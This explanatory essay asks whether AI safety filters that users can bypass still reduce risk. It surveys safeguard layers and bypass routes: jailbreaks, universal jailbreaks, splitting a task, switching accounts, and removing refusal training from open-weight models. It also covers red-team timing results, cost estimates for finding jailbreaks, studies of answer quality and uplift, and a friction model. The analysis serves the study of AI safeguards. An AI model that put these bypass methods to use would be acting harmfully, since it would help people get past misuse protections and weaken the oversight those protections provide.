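# Do AI safety filters that users can bypass reduce risk?

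## What are AI safety filters, and how do people get around them?

An AI safety filter is any measure a provider uses that is meant to stop users from getting harmful output from an AI model. Models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are general-purpose systems that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks for users. Knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher can also help someone who wants to make a pathogen, and a model that finds software flaws can help people repair them or break in. Providers want to sell these abilities for useful work while blocking harmful uses.

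Some AI safety measures filter text, while others act on the model's training or the user's account, so the broader term is "safety layer". Providers use several layers because none is reliable alone, a practice security engineers call defence in depth.

### The layers, in the order a request meets them

Providers can restrict access based on who the user is. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some holders of consumer accounts for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Users may be asked when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks, according to Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*. A stricter approach is to reserve a model for approved users. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, for the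 general public, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI's comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted security experts more capable and more permissive models in graduated tiers.

The user's identity matters because the text of a request often does not show whether it is harmful. A penetration tester, whom a firm pays to break into its own network, asks for much the same help as a thief. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) therefore proposes software that sorts the model's output into risk categories and then checks whether the user has the verification that the category requires, such as an institutional affiliation.

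The request first goes to an input classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that reads it and blocks it if it looks harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company makes one. The developers start from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, which permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. They have Claude generate many sample requests and answers of both kinds, translate them into other languages, rewrite some in the style of known attacks, and train the classifier on the result.

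Developers also have to decide how readily the classifier should block requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifier to block some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous borderline ones get through. Innocent requests that get blocked are called false positives. Instead of refusing a blocked request outright, Fable 5 passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

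A request that passes the input classifier reaches the main model, which has been through refusal training. Its developers have shown it examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, and rewarded it for answers that human or AI raters preferred, until it declines such requests on its own. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, this training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities, so a bypass can still reach the dangerous knowledge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also judges refusal training not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, and describes separate input and output classifiers as standard for the most advanced models. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, 86% of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts succeeded against a 2024 version of Claude alone, and 4.4% succeeded when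 classifiers screened its inputs and outputs. The prompts were a fixed set, so the test did not measure how well the classifiers would stop a human attacker who adapts.

The second classifier, the output classifier, reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway, which helps when an innocent-looking question leads to a dangerous reply. Developers can also monitor answers with probes, which are very small classifiers that read the model's internal computations instead of its words and cost much less to run.

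The remaining layer works after the model has answered. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes each interaction, then examines the summaries together to find misuse that shows only in aggregate. The company keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, partly for this purpose. Penalties range from a warning to the loss of the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts and 398,000 appeals for January to June 2026, and a little over a tenth of the appeals succeeded. The bans cover every kind of breach, including using Claude from a country where the company does not offer it, so the total does not measure how many people asked for something dangerous.

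Many requests don't go through every safety filter. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that companies may build extra monitoring for only one subject. Safeguards against biological misuse are among the strongest, and those for other subjects are often much easier to bypass. Even in a well-defended subject, the institute's testers sometimes got a direct answer to a malicious request without using any bypass technique.

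### Four ways round

A bypass is any way around a safety layer. The best-known method is rewording a request so that the classifiers and the model fail to recognise it or mistake it for a permissible one. A bypass that works through the prompt is called a jailbreak. Most jailbreaks unlock one specific behaviour. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful requests.

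A user can split a task into parts that each look harmless, without disguising any of them. Each part then gets past a classifier that judges one message at a time. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a known weakness of classifiers, as well as the variant in which the parts are sent from different accounts. Later monitoring is most likely to detect the splitting because it looks at patterns across many requests.

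People can also get around filters by switching accounts or products. A banned user can open a new account, though identity checks are partly meant to make this harder. Someone refused by one company can try a competitor, and products vary a good deal in how hard they are to jailbreak. Among very recent systems, AISI found some that could be jailbroken with basic, widely circulated methods and others that took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

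Users can also turn to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware without going through a provider. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove these models' refusal training, that users can switch off any accompanying classifier, and that developers cannot patch weaknesses in copies they no longer host. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a policy overview from the GPT-4 era, Clifford had already cited a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several Llama models, Meta's open-weight series, for under $200. Switching to an open-weight model lets a user avoid all of a provider's safeguards, including bans. This movement of blocked misuse to another tool is called displacement.

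### Who is trying, and what they could do

Many of the people who try to get past filters are casual users who are bored or curious and give up after minutes. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey, found that about a quarter of the chatbot users in its sample (168 men and 60 women) had jailbroken a chatbot. They said they did so to explore the limits, to amuse themselves or to get information the chatbot had refused to give, though people with a criminal purpose have every reason not to mention it in a survey.

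*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examined logs of real conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary chat. As newer models came in, replies became less toxic while users' attempts stayed about the same. This is decent evidence that filters work on ordinary users. It is weaker evidence that they reduce danger, because toxicity doesn't measure how useful a reply is for causing harm, and the most skilled attackers may not appear in such logs.

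Opportunistic users intend harm but aren't strongly committed to using AI to cause it. They might generate a batch of scam messages or a humiliating fake picture of a former partner if doing so is easy, but give up if it isn't.

A determined novice, who lacks training in the field but will spend days or months on the project, perhaps has the most to gain from a model. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. This gain over what a person could do without the model is called uplift. Skilled professionals need less uplift because they could do much of the work unaided. They mostly want speed, or help with the few steps they can't do alone.

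Expertise in a harmful field and expertise in handling language models are different skills, and a person may have only one of them. The draft scale that Anthropic has proposed for grading jailbreaks scores them separately. A good virologist may be very bad at jailbreaking, and someone who is good at it may be unable to tell a working protocol from a plausible wrong one.

How much a filter helps also depends on the type of harm. Scams, fake images and crude malware do limited damage each time, and the total depends on how many people go through with it, so a filter that turns away most of those who try prevents most of the harm. But a single engineered pathogen or attack on a power grid could be catastrophic once models are capable enough, as Clifford observed. For these harms, a filter achieves very little if it turns away ninety-nine curious people but lets through the one person who intends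 harm.

### What the public record of bypasses leaves out

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though in some cases the expert time needed had risen from minutes to hours. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says full robustness is "probably impossible" for any model, but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 as of 30 June 2026. By the model's launch three weeks earlier, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, though AISI had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

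The public hears more about successful attempts to bypass filters than about failed ones. A researcher who breaks a filter publishes the result and may collect a prize, while the attempts of someone who gives up after twenty minutes appear only in the company's logs. So even if every filter can be bypassed, it doesn't follow that filters do nothing.

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5, having learned of a bypass. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company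 is not a neutral judge of its own product, but it was right to ask how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do, since we can't tell that just from knowing a bypass happened.

Failed attempts to bypass filters are rarely counted. Anthropic did count them in a week-long public contest in February 2025, which invited people to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons from an older Claude model protected by classifiers. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four cleared all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the other 335 did not. The successes drew more attention than the failures, and The Decoder, a technology news site, added a "jailbreak update" to its story on the system.

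A contest is an imperfect guide to real misuse. This one was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week when it could have repaired them. But a serious attacker could work for longer than a week or use a different model.

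Reported success rates also mean little without the number of tries, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compared eight jailbreak methods, varied the number of attempts allowed for two of them, and separately gave the model unchanged requests several times. Published bypasses show that filters can fail, but estimating how many people give up or how many criminals succeed unnoticed requires other evidence, because neither group publishes its attempts.

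There are competing explanations of how a bypassable filter might be useful, and more than one could be true. It may create friction by adding time, money, skill or risk to a harmful act, so that some people give up even though others get through. It may deter people from trying at all, because they expect the provider to detect and punish them. It may reduce liability, which mainly benefits the company, by letting it show a court or regulator that it took precautions. It may also signal to governments, customers and rivals how seriously the company takes misuse. Sceptics say that filters are for show, and that they obstruct honest users, stop nobody who means harm, and let everyone feel that something has been done.

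## How much effort does a bypass take, and what does it yield?

How much a filter reduces risk once people can bypass it depends on how long the first success takes, whether the same method then works for other requests and other people, and how good the answers are. The filter still provides most of its protection if a bypass takes a specialist a week, works once and produces a muddled answer, but it provides almost none if anybody can copy the bypass from a forum and get the model's best work.

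### Hours of expert work

The most useful figures on time come from AISI, which had tested more than 30 leading systems by the end of 2025. Its red team, which attacks systems so that defenders can fix the flaws it finds, works with most of the leading companies. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the team, described looking for new attacks as its day-to-day work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the testers sending thousands of automated prompts to a model that had declined a dangerous request, until it gave them a recipe.

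AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, in tests of biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On the later one, the expert had to devise a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

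The 40-fold figure comes from a single pair of models, and the two times don't measure quite the same thing. The ten minutes were spent applying a bypass that somebody else had discovered, and don't include the hours that person spent finding it. If the seven-hour method became public and the company failed to fix it, the next user might need only minutes too. So part of the increase comes from fixing known bypasses, which is real progress but needs constant upkeep. Counting expert hours also leaves out the cost of running the automated part of an attack. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", but says that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear of a seven-hour result.

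Later figures are in the same range. In spring 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help with hacking. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, but AISI could not verify how effective the final version was.

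For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, but it didn't find them all. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

OpenAI reports a large improvement since then. On its jailbreak tests for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests use attacks that OpenAI already had, so they don't measure how long a specialist would need to find a new one, as AISI's hours do.

 

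A committed attacker can spare six or seven hours. But most people who try to get past a filter are neither experts nor committed, and delaying even those who are both can lower the risk in ways that the number of hours doesn't measure.

### Differences between companies and between subjects

Protection varies so much that a single figure for "AI filters" would mislead. In one example Davies gives, his team took about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. When the team compared the latest models from different providers, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. This variation helps explain why a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while people post harmful answers from the same model on social media.

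The differences come mostly from how much companies choose to spend on safeguards, though AISI notes that a subject with few innocent uses may also be easier to defend, since blocking it has little effect on honest users. Smarter models don't necessarily resist attacks better. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

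*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, put prices on the gap between companies. The researchers tested four flagship models in July 2026 with a toolkit that combines known attack techniques, most from public sources. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

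| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are not market prices. The researchers found no bypass for two of the models, so the $14,000 figure for those two is a statistical lower bound calculated from the failed search. The true cost could be far higher, or a different kind of attack could be much cheaper.

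How well GPT-5.5's safeguards hold up depends heavily on the kind of attack. Timm and colleagues also tested this model and found no universal jailbreak, although AISI's experts had earlier made one in six hours. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain some of the difference. But the FAR.AI tests also excluded all attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because such attacks tend to be more complex and resource-intensive. A zero in the table therefore means that low-effort, ready-made attacks fail. That is good protection against opportunists, but much weaker evidence of protection against a skilled team with time to spare.

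The same tests show a company improving in one subject but not in others. Ten of the experts' combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, and none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends on its weakest capable models, because an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. This is plausible for determined users, but tests of the models can't measure how many people actually switch after a refusal.

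### One success, used many times

A universal jailbreak is valuable because the effort per answer falls each time it is reused. If someone spends seven hours on a jailbreak that then works for 200 questions, that is about two minutes per question. Most of the universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found at random worked in only one subject, while the experts' combinations more often worked in three or more.

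Sharing a bypass can reduce the effort the next person needs to almost nothing, as AISI's ten-minute result shows. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that about fifteen minutes of ordinary web searching could turn up the building blocks for some of the attacks that succeeded in the FAR.AI tests.

Someone who finds the building blocks of an attack still has to make them work, however. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched widely circulated prompts, so they took the underlying idea and wrote a new version instead of copying public prompts word for word. Even when a patch doesn't remove the weakness, it stops people who can only copy and paste, unless they use the prompt before it is patched. People who understand why the attack worked can often adapt it.

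OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds mitigations and retests. It also tests new models against old attacks, and reports doing so for GPT-6 Astra. This makes a particular method harder to reuse but does less to stop similar methods. Penligent reports that AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find attacks similar to those OpenAI had already dealt with.

Publishing a jailbreak helps other people use it but lets the provider find and fix the weakness, so anyone who wants a method to last has a reason to keep it secret. The jailbreaks on public forums may therefore not be representative of the ones serious attackers have.

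### How good are the answers?

Getting past a refusal doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Some jailbreaks surround the request with so much other material that the model does the task badly. Researchers call this loss of quality a "jailbreak tax". It is hard to measure because checking whether a model's bomb instructions work, for example, would require someone with expertise to build the bomb.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to decline questions about mathematics or biology, applied eight jailbreaks, and checked the answers against an answer key. They could not retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they reworded school arithmetic questions to be about bombs and other alarming topics, and the model refused 92.8% of them.

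They define the tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but gets 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%. The calculation counts only the questions the jailbroken model answers, so any remaining refusals are an additional loss to the attacker.

The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among jailbreaks that were about equally good at getting past the refusal. Attacks that substantially reworded the task tended to reduce accuracy the most. A success rate that counts any non-refusal as a success can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker gains.

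The result was encouraging for defenders, but it is weaker for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave the models five biology and science tests. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a sensible attacker would.

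When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every test than the mid-range Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. More capable models seem better able to focus on the question despite the clutter that a jailbreak adds.

Jailbreaks that get past filters vary widely in how much they reduce the model's ability, which the average doesn't show. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks could get 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers Anthropic had in service. Most got almost nothing through. Some elaborate ones got between 52% and 92% through but reduced the model's ability by about a third. One automated attack got 92% to 100% through and reduced ability by less than 5%. A single run of it produced 135 interchangeable versions,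 so a provider would gain little by blocking them one at a time.

A weaker attacker may therefore still get degraded answers from a jailbreak, while a strong one can avoid this. Consistent with this, the universal jailbreaks that AISI's experts found gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on degraded answers when they argue that a model is safe to release. This admission is fairly credible because it comes from a developer that makes such arguments itself.

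Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied mostly on recall. In a preliminary trial of a longer agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. But that figure averages several attacks, and an attacker needs only the best one. Penligent reports that the jailbreaks AISI found for GPT-5.6 supported long hacking tasks with no apparent loss of performance.

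Both studies used harmless questions as stand-ins for harmful ones, and Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models. Neither study observed people trying to act on the answers.

### What novices got from filtered models

Experts and automated tools carried out the attacks in all of these tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They did all the tasks on a computer ("in silico").

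The participants worked on problems from eight task sets and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds such as English and film, alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each worked under only one of these conditions. Those with AI could compare answers from several commercial models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

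The main result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large gain, though novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and human experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Novices also had trouble telling good answers from bad. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they averaged about 45%. A jailbreak that lowers the quality of answers without obvious signs could therefore set back a novice's plans more than an expert's.

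Zhang and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use, but the evidence doesn't support it. They report in their summary that 89.6% of participants with AI said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information (information with both beneficial and harmful uses) despite the safeguards, and they infer their conclusion from this.

After each task, participants wrote a paragraph or more of notes. The suggested questions covered where they had got stuck and when the AI had been unhelpful or frustrating, but nobody asked them about safeguards. Another AI model then read the notes and labelled any that mentioned a struggle with safety filters. It applied that label to 10.4% of participants, and the 89.6% figure is the remainder. Someone who met a refusal, switched to another model and didn't write about it would count as having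 had no difficulty.

The labelling also looks unreliable. A separate label, "LLM refusal", appears for 24.7% of the group with AI and 22.1% of the group without it, who had no model that could refuse them. Either the label doesn't mean what its name suggests, or the labelling model mislabelled many notes. The percentages for the AI group all correspond to whole numbers out of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the study probably counted some people more than once. The 10.4% would then be eight cases out of 77.

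A more basic problem is that the filters may never have been meant to block most of these questions. Two of the task sets, the virology test and a general set of biology research questions called LAB-Bench, also supplied material for Zhu and colleagues, who used it because they regarded the questions as harmless. A filter that lets such questions through is working as its makers intended. One can argue that it should block them, but that is a different criticism from saying that novices bypassed it.

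One task, designing a new biological agent, was closer to what filters are meant to block. When the researchers gave it to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. It was also the only task set on which novices with AI did no better than novices without it, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues think this was because both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. Refusals might also have contributed, but the study can't separate the two effects.

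The models were also early compared with those whose safeguards AISI and FAR.AI tested later. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safety rules and which became available halfway through the study.

Zhang and colleagues give good evidence that commercial models help novices with difficult biology questions that filters let through. To find out how much help the filters prevent, researchers would have to give one group the filtered models and another the same models without filters, then ask both groups questions that the filters are supposed to block.

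## How can a barrier that people can pass still lower risk?

The friction argument is that people who want to do harm have limited time to spend on it, and a filter can use up some of that time. Someone who gives a project a month but loses every second day to getting past refusals does about two weeks' work. Some people in that position will give up before they succeed, even though the filter never stopped any of them for long. How much this lowers risk depends on how patient people are, how much faster the AI model makes them, and how much of that gain they lose to the filter.

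*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) turns the argument into a formula. It is meant for developers that have measured how long testers take to get past their safeguards and want to know what that time implies about the risk of a large-scale disaster. AISI, which helped write the paper, presents the formula in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as the link between a safeguard's performance in tests and the risk that remains.

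### The formula

The formula covers novices who work alone, with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if the person puts in more than two weeks. They use these quantities:

- a is the number of attempts expected in a year.
- D is the damage expected from an attempt that succeeds.
- T is the time a person will spend before giving up. It varies from person to person, with probability density f(t).
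- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time t on it.
- Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day when there is no filter.
- E(r) is the total time a person spends getting past filters to have r requests answered.

The success curve p(t) has three versions: p_none for a world without the AI model, p_pre for the model with no filters, and p_post for the model with filters. In each case the risk is

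R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. It averages the chance of success over impatient and patient people. The uplift from the filtered model is its risk minus the risk without AI.

The filter comes in through one further equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without a filter, r requests take r/Q days. With one, they take r/Q + E(r) days, after which the person has the same chance of success as an unfiltered user has after r/Q days. In this formula, a filter delays success but never makes it impossible, so its effect depends on whether the person keeps trying that long.

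Equation 2 in the paper, which gives the risk without AI, mistakenly uses the unfiltered curve p_pre where the paper's definitions require p_none. Used as written, it would overstate the risk without AI, and subtracting that figure would make a filtered model look safer than no model.

Experts on the particular threat have to estimate a, D, the spread of T and the no-AI curve. Tests of the unfiltered model inform p_pre and Q. To estimate E(r), the developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests, which its members may try in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unfiltered model's answer. The developer then plots requests fulfilled against time spent, adding time for each ban a tester would have received. Paid specialists should be better at this than most novices, so the measurement probably understates how long the filter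 would delay a novice. The other inputs are much less certain, since nobody can observe how many people set out to cause mass casualties each year or how long they keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

They also admit that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose each one so that it errs towards caution. The formula fixes the number of attempts in advance, so it leaves out anyone whom a filter discourages from starting. It assumes that people send the same requests in the same order with or without a filter, so nobody stops using the AI model or switches to another. It also assumes that an AI model can affect risk only by saving people time, so it ignores anyone who gets the idea for an attempt from a chatbot.

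### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the formula behaves. They are not estimates of any real risk. Suppose that with an unfiltered model the chance of success after t days is

p_pre(t) = 1 − exp(−t/100)

which comes to 1% after one day, 26% after 30 days and 63% after 100. Without AI everything goes ten times more slowly, so p_none(t) = 1 − exp(−t/1000). Let T follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. Half of the people then give up within three weeks, and about one in 28 is still going after 100 days.

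For curves of this shape, the integral gives the chance that an attempt succeeds as m/(m + s), where m is the mean patience in days and s is the number of days in the exponent. That chance is 30/130, or 23.1%, with the unfiltered model and 30/1030, or 2.9%, without AI.

Suppose a filter that everyone can bypass adds one day of evasion for each useful day. The whole project then takes twice as long, s becomes 200, and success falls to 30/230, or 13.0%. That is 44% fewer successes than without the filter, even though everyone gets past it every time. If evasion takes nine days for each useful day, s becomes 1,000 and success falls to 2.9%, the same as with no AI.

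An obstacle that people face only once has a much smaller effect. Suppose the bypass takes one day to find and then keeps working. About 3% of people give up during that day, the rest continue at full speed, and the success rate falls only to 22.3%.

| Cost of getting past the filter | Success per attempt | Share of the AI model's added risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 0% |
| One day, once | 22.3% | about 4% |
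| One extra day for each useful day | 13.0% | about 50% |
| Nine extra days for each useful day | 2.9% | 100% |

The example is greatly simplified. More than a third of these people would give up within two weeks, so by Clymer and colleagues' definition they would never have made an attempt. The success curve also rises fastest on the first day, which is unrealistic for a project with several stages. Including those stages makes recurring delays matter more. If the project had two consecutive stages, each taking 50 days on average with the unfiltered model, the success rate would be 14.1%. A filter that doubled the time each stage takes would cut the rate to 5.3%. That is a 62% fall, compared with 44% in the original example, because people can run out of patience at either stage.

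### One-off and recurring costs

A one-time delay is enough to stop most users who have little patience. If casual users will spend an hour on average, again with an exponential spread, and the bypass takes seven hours to find, only about one in 1,100 of them (exp(−7)) will last that long. The filter therefore prevents 99.9% of their successes, whatever the shape of the success curve.

In AISI's biology tests, its expert needed about seven hours to bypass the better-defended system. For the determined people in the worked example, losing that much time, roughly one working day, lowers the chance of success only from 23.1% to 22.3%. A one-off obstacle would have to take them about 21 days to halve their chance.

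The same filter can therefore stop nearly all casual users while barely hindering determined ones. Testers most often report the time to a first universal jailbreak, which mainly shows how well the filter works against casual users. For determined users, the effort needed to get the tenth and the hundredth answers matters more. In a full plot of E(r), the height at the first request would show the one-off effort, and the slope after that would show the recurring effort.

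With a universal jailbreak, users have to work out how to bypass the filter only once instead of repeatedly. After somebody shares it, bypassing the filter may take too little effort to deter even casual users. In the worked example, the figure for determined people would rise from 13.0% with the filter back to nearly 23.1%.

Providers can patch jailbreaks so that users have to keep finding new ones. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical case, the developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that its output classifiers catch, that appear on the internet or that people submit for a reward. Clymer and colleagues assume that more than three answers a day wouldn't help a novice further, because the rest of the project takes up most of each day. Even a universal jailbreak therefore yields about three useful answers before the novice has to look for another. A tester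 with the same jailbreak could get through all the test requests in one sitting, so the developer also patches after every three answers during tests.

Patching makes a filter harder to bypass only if the developer notices the jailbreak and the patch also blocks similar ones. Automated attacks like the one on Anthropic's classifiers can produce these variants in large numbers.

### After a universal jailbreak spreads

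Clymer and colleagues also estimated how quickly risk would rise if the filters failed completely. They simulated many deployments in which novices begin attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day. From then on, people partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the unfiltered rate. With the paper's example settings, the annual rate of expected harm took three months to pass the developer's limit. In the paper, the developer has one month to respond by repairing its safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access to the model.

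The delay exists because this kind of harm takes a lot of work to cause. Someone who gets the jailbreak today may still need months to finish the project. If the delay is three months and the developer needs one month to respond, it could take two months to notice that risk was rising and still respond in time. But the three-month figure depends on settings that the researchers chose as an example, and they describe the one-month figure as arbitrary.

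The simulation assumes that once the filters fail, the AI model is as useful as one without filters. This is a little pessimistic because some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, though the best ones now do so very little. The simulation also assumes that a person's rate of progress depends only on which model they use and how likely they already are to succeed. Someone who took a long time to get halfway therefore speeds up as soon as the filters fail.

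The most doubtful assumption is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. News that a leading model will now answer anything might attract people who otherwise wouldn't have tried, and risk would then pass the limit sooner. AISI expects the number of people looking for ways past a filter to grow during a deployment anyway, so under the paper's approach, testers keep attacking the safeguards after release. Also, only a developer that hosts its own model can restrict access as a last resort.

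### Few requests and patient people

The effort needed for each answer adds up for someone who needs 300 answers over several months, but someone who needs only three makes that effort three times, after which the slope of E(r) no longer matters. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm. If the harm also follows within days, a response that takes a month comes far too late, and they leave that problem open. They add that some harms, such as those from malware, can be caused by many routes. A set of test requests can easily miss some of these routes, so the measured delay may be for a harder route than the one an attacker takes.

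Scam messages and humiliating fake images take few requests to make, but the one-time effort of bypassing a filter still deters the many impatient people who might make them. The risk remains serious when a harm takes few requests, does great damage and attracts someone patient enough to get past the filter.

Recurring delays also prevent a smaller share of successes when people are more patient. If mean patience in the worked example is 300 days instead of 30, 75% of people succeed with the unfiltered model and 60% succeed when the filter doubles the time needed. The filter then prevents 20% of successes, compared with 44% when mean patience is 30 days.

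The formula can hide this because it uses one average figure for damage, no matter who succeeds. Suppose that one attempt in ten comes from people whose mean patience is 300 days, and that a success by one of them would do ten times as much damage as a success by anyone else. The filter that doubles the time would then prevent 37% of successes but only 25% of the damage. Something like this seems fairly likely in practice, since someone who will work on a weapon for a year may well be aiming at something worse than someone who gives up after a month. The formula also leaves out well-funded groups and trained scientists.

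### Uplift as the upper limit

A filter cannot remove more risk than the AI model adds. In the worked example, a cost of nine extra days for each useful day already brings success down to the no-AI level. Raising the cost to nineteen days would gain nothing, because people would do better to ignore the model and work without it. The most a filter can prevent is therefore the difference between the unfiltered risk and the no-AI risk, which is the unfiltered model's uplift. (There is a possible exception. A model that gave plausible but wrong answers might leave people worse off than having no AI, and Zhang and colleagues favour such answers over refusals, though their study did not test the two against each other.)

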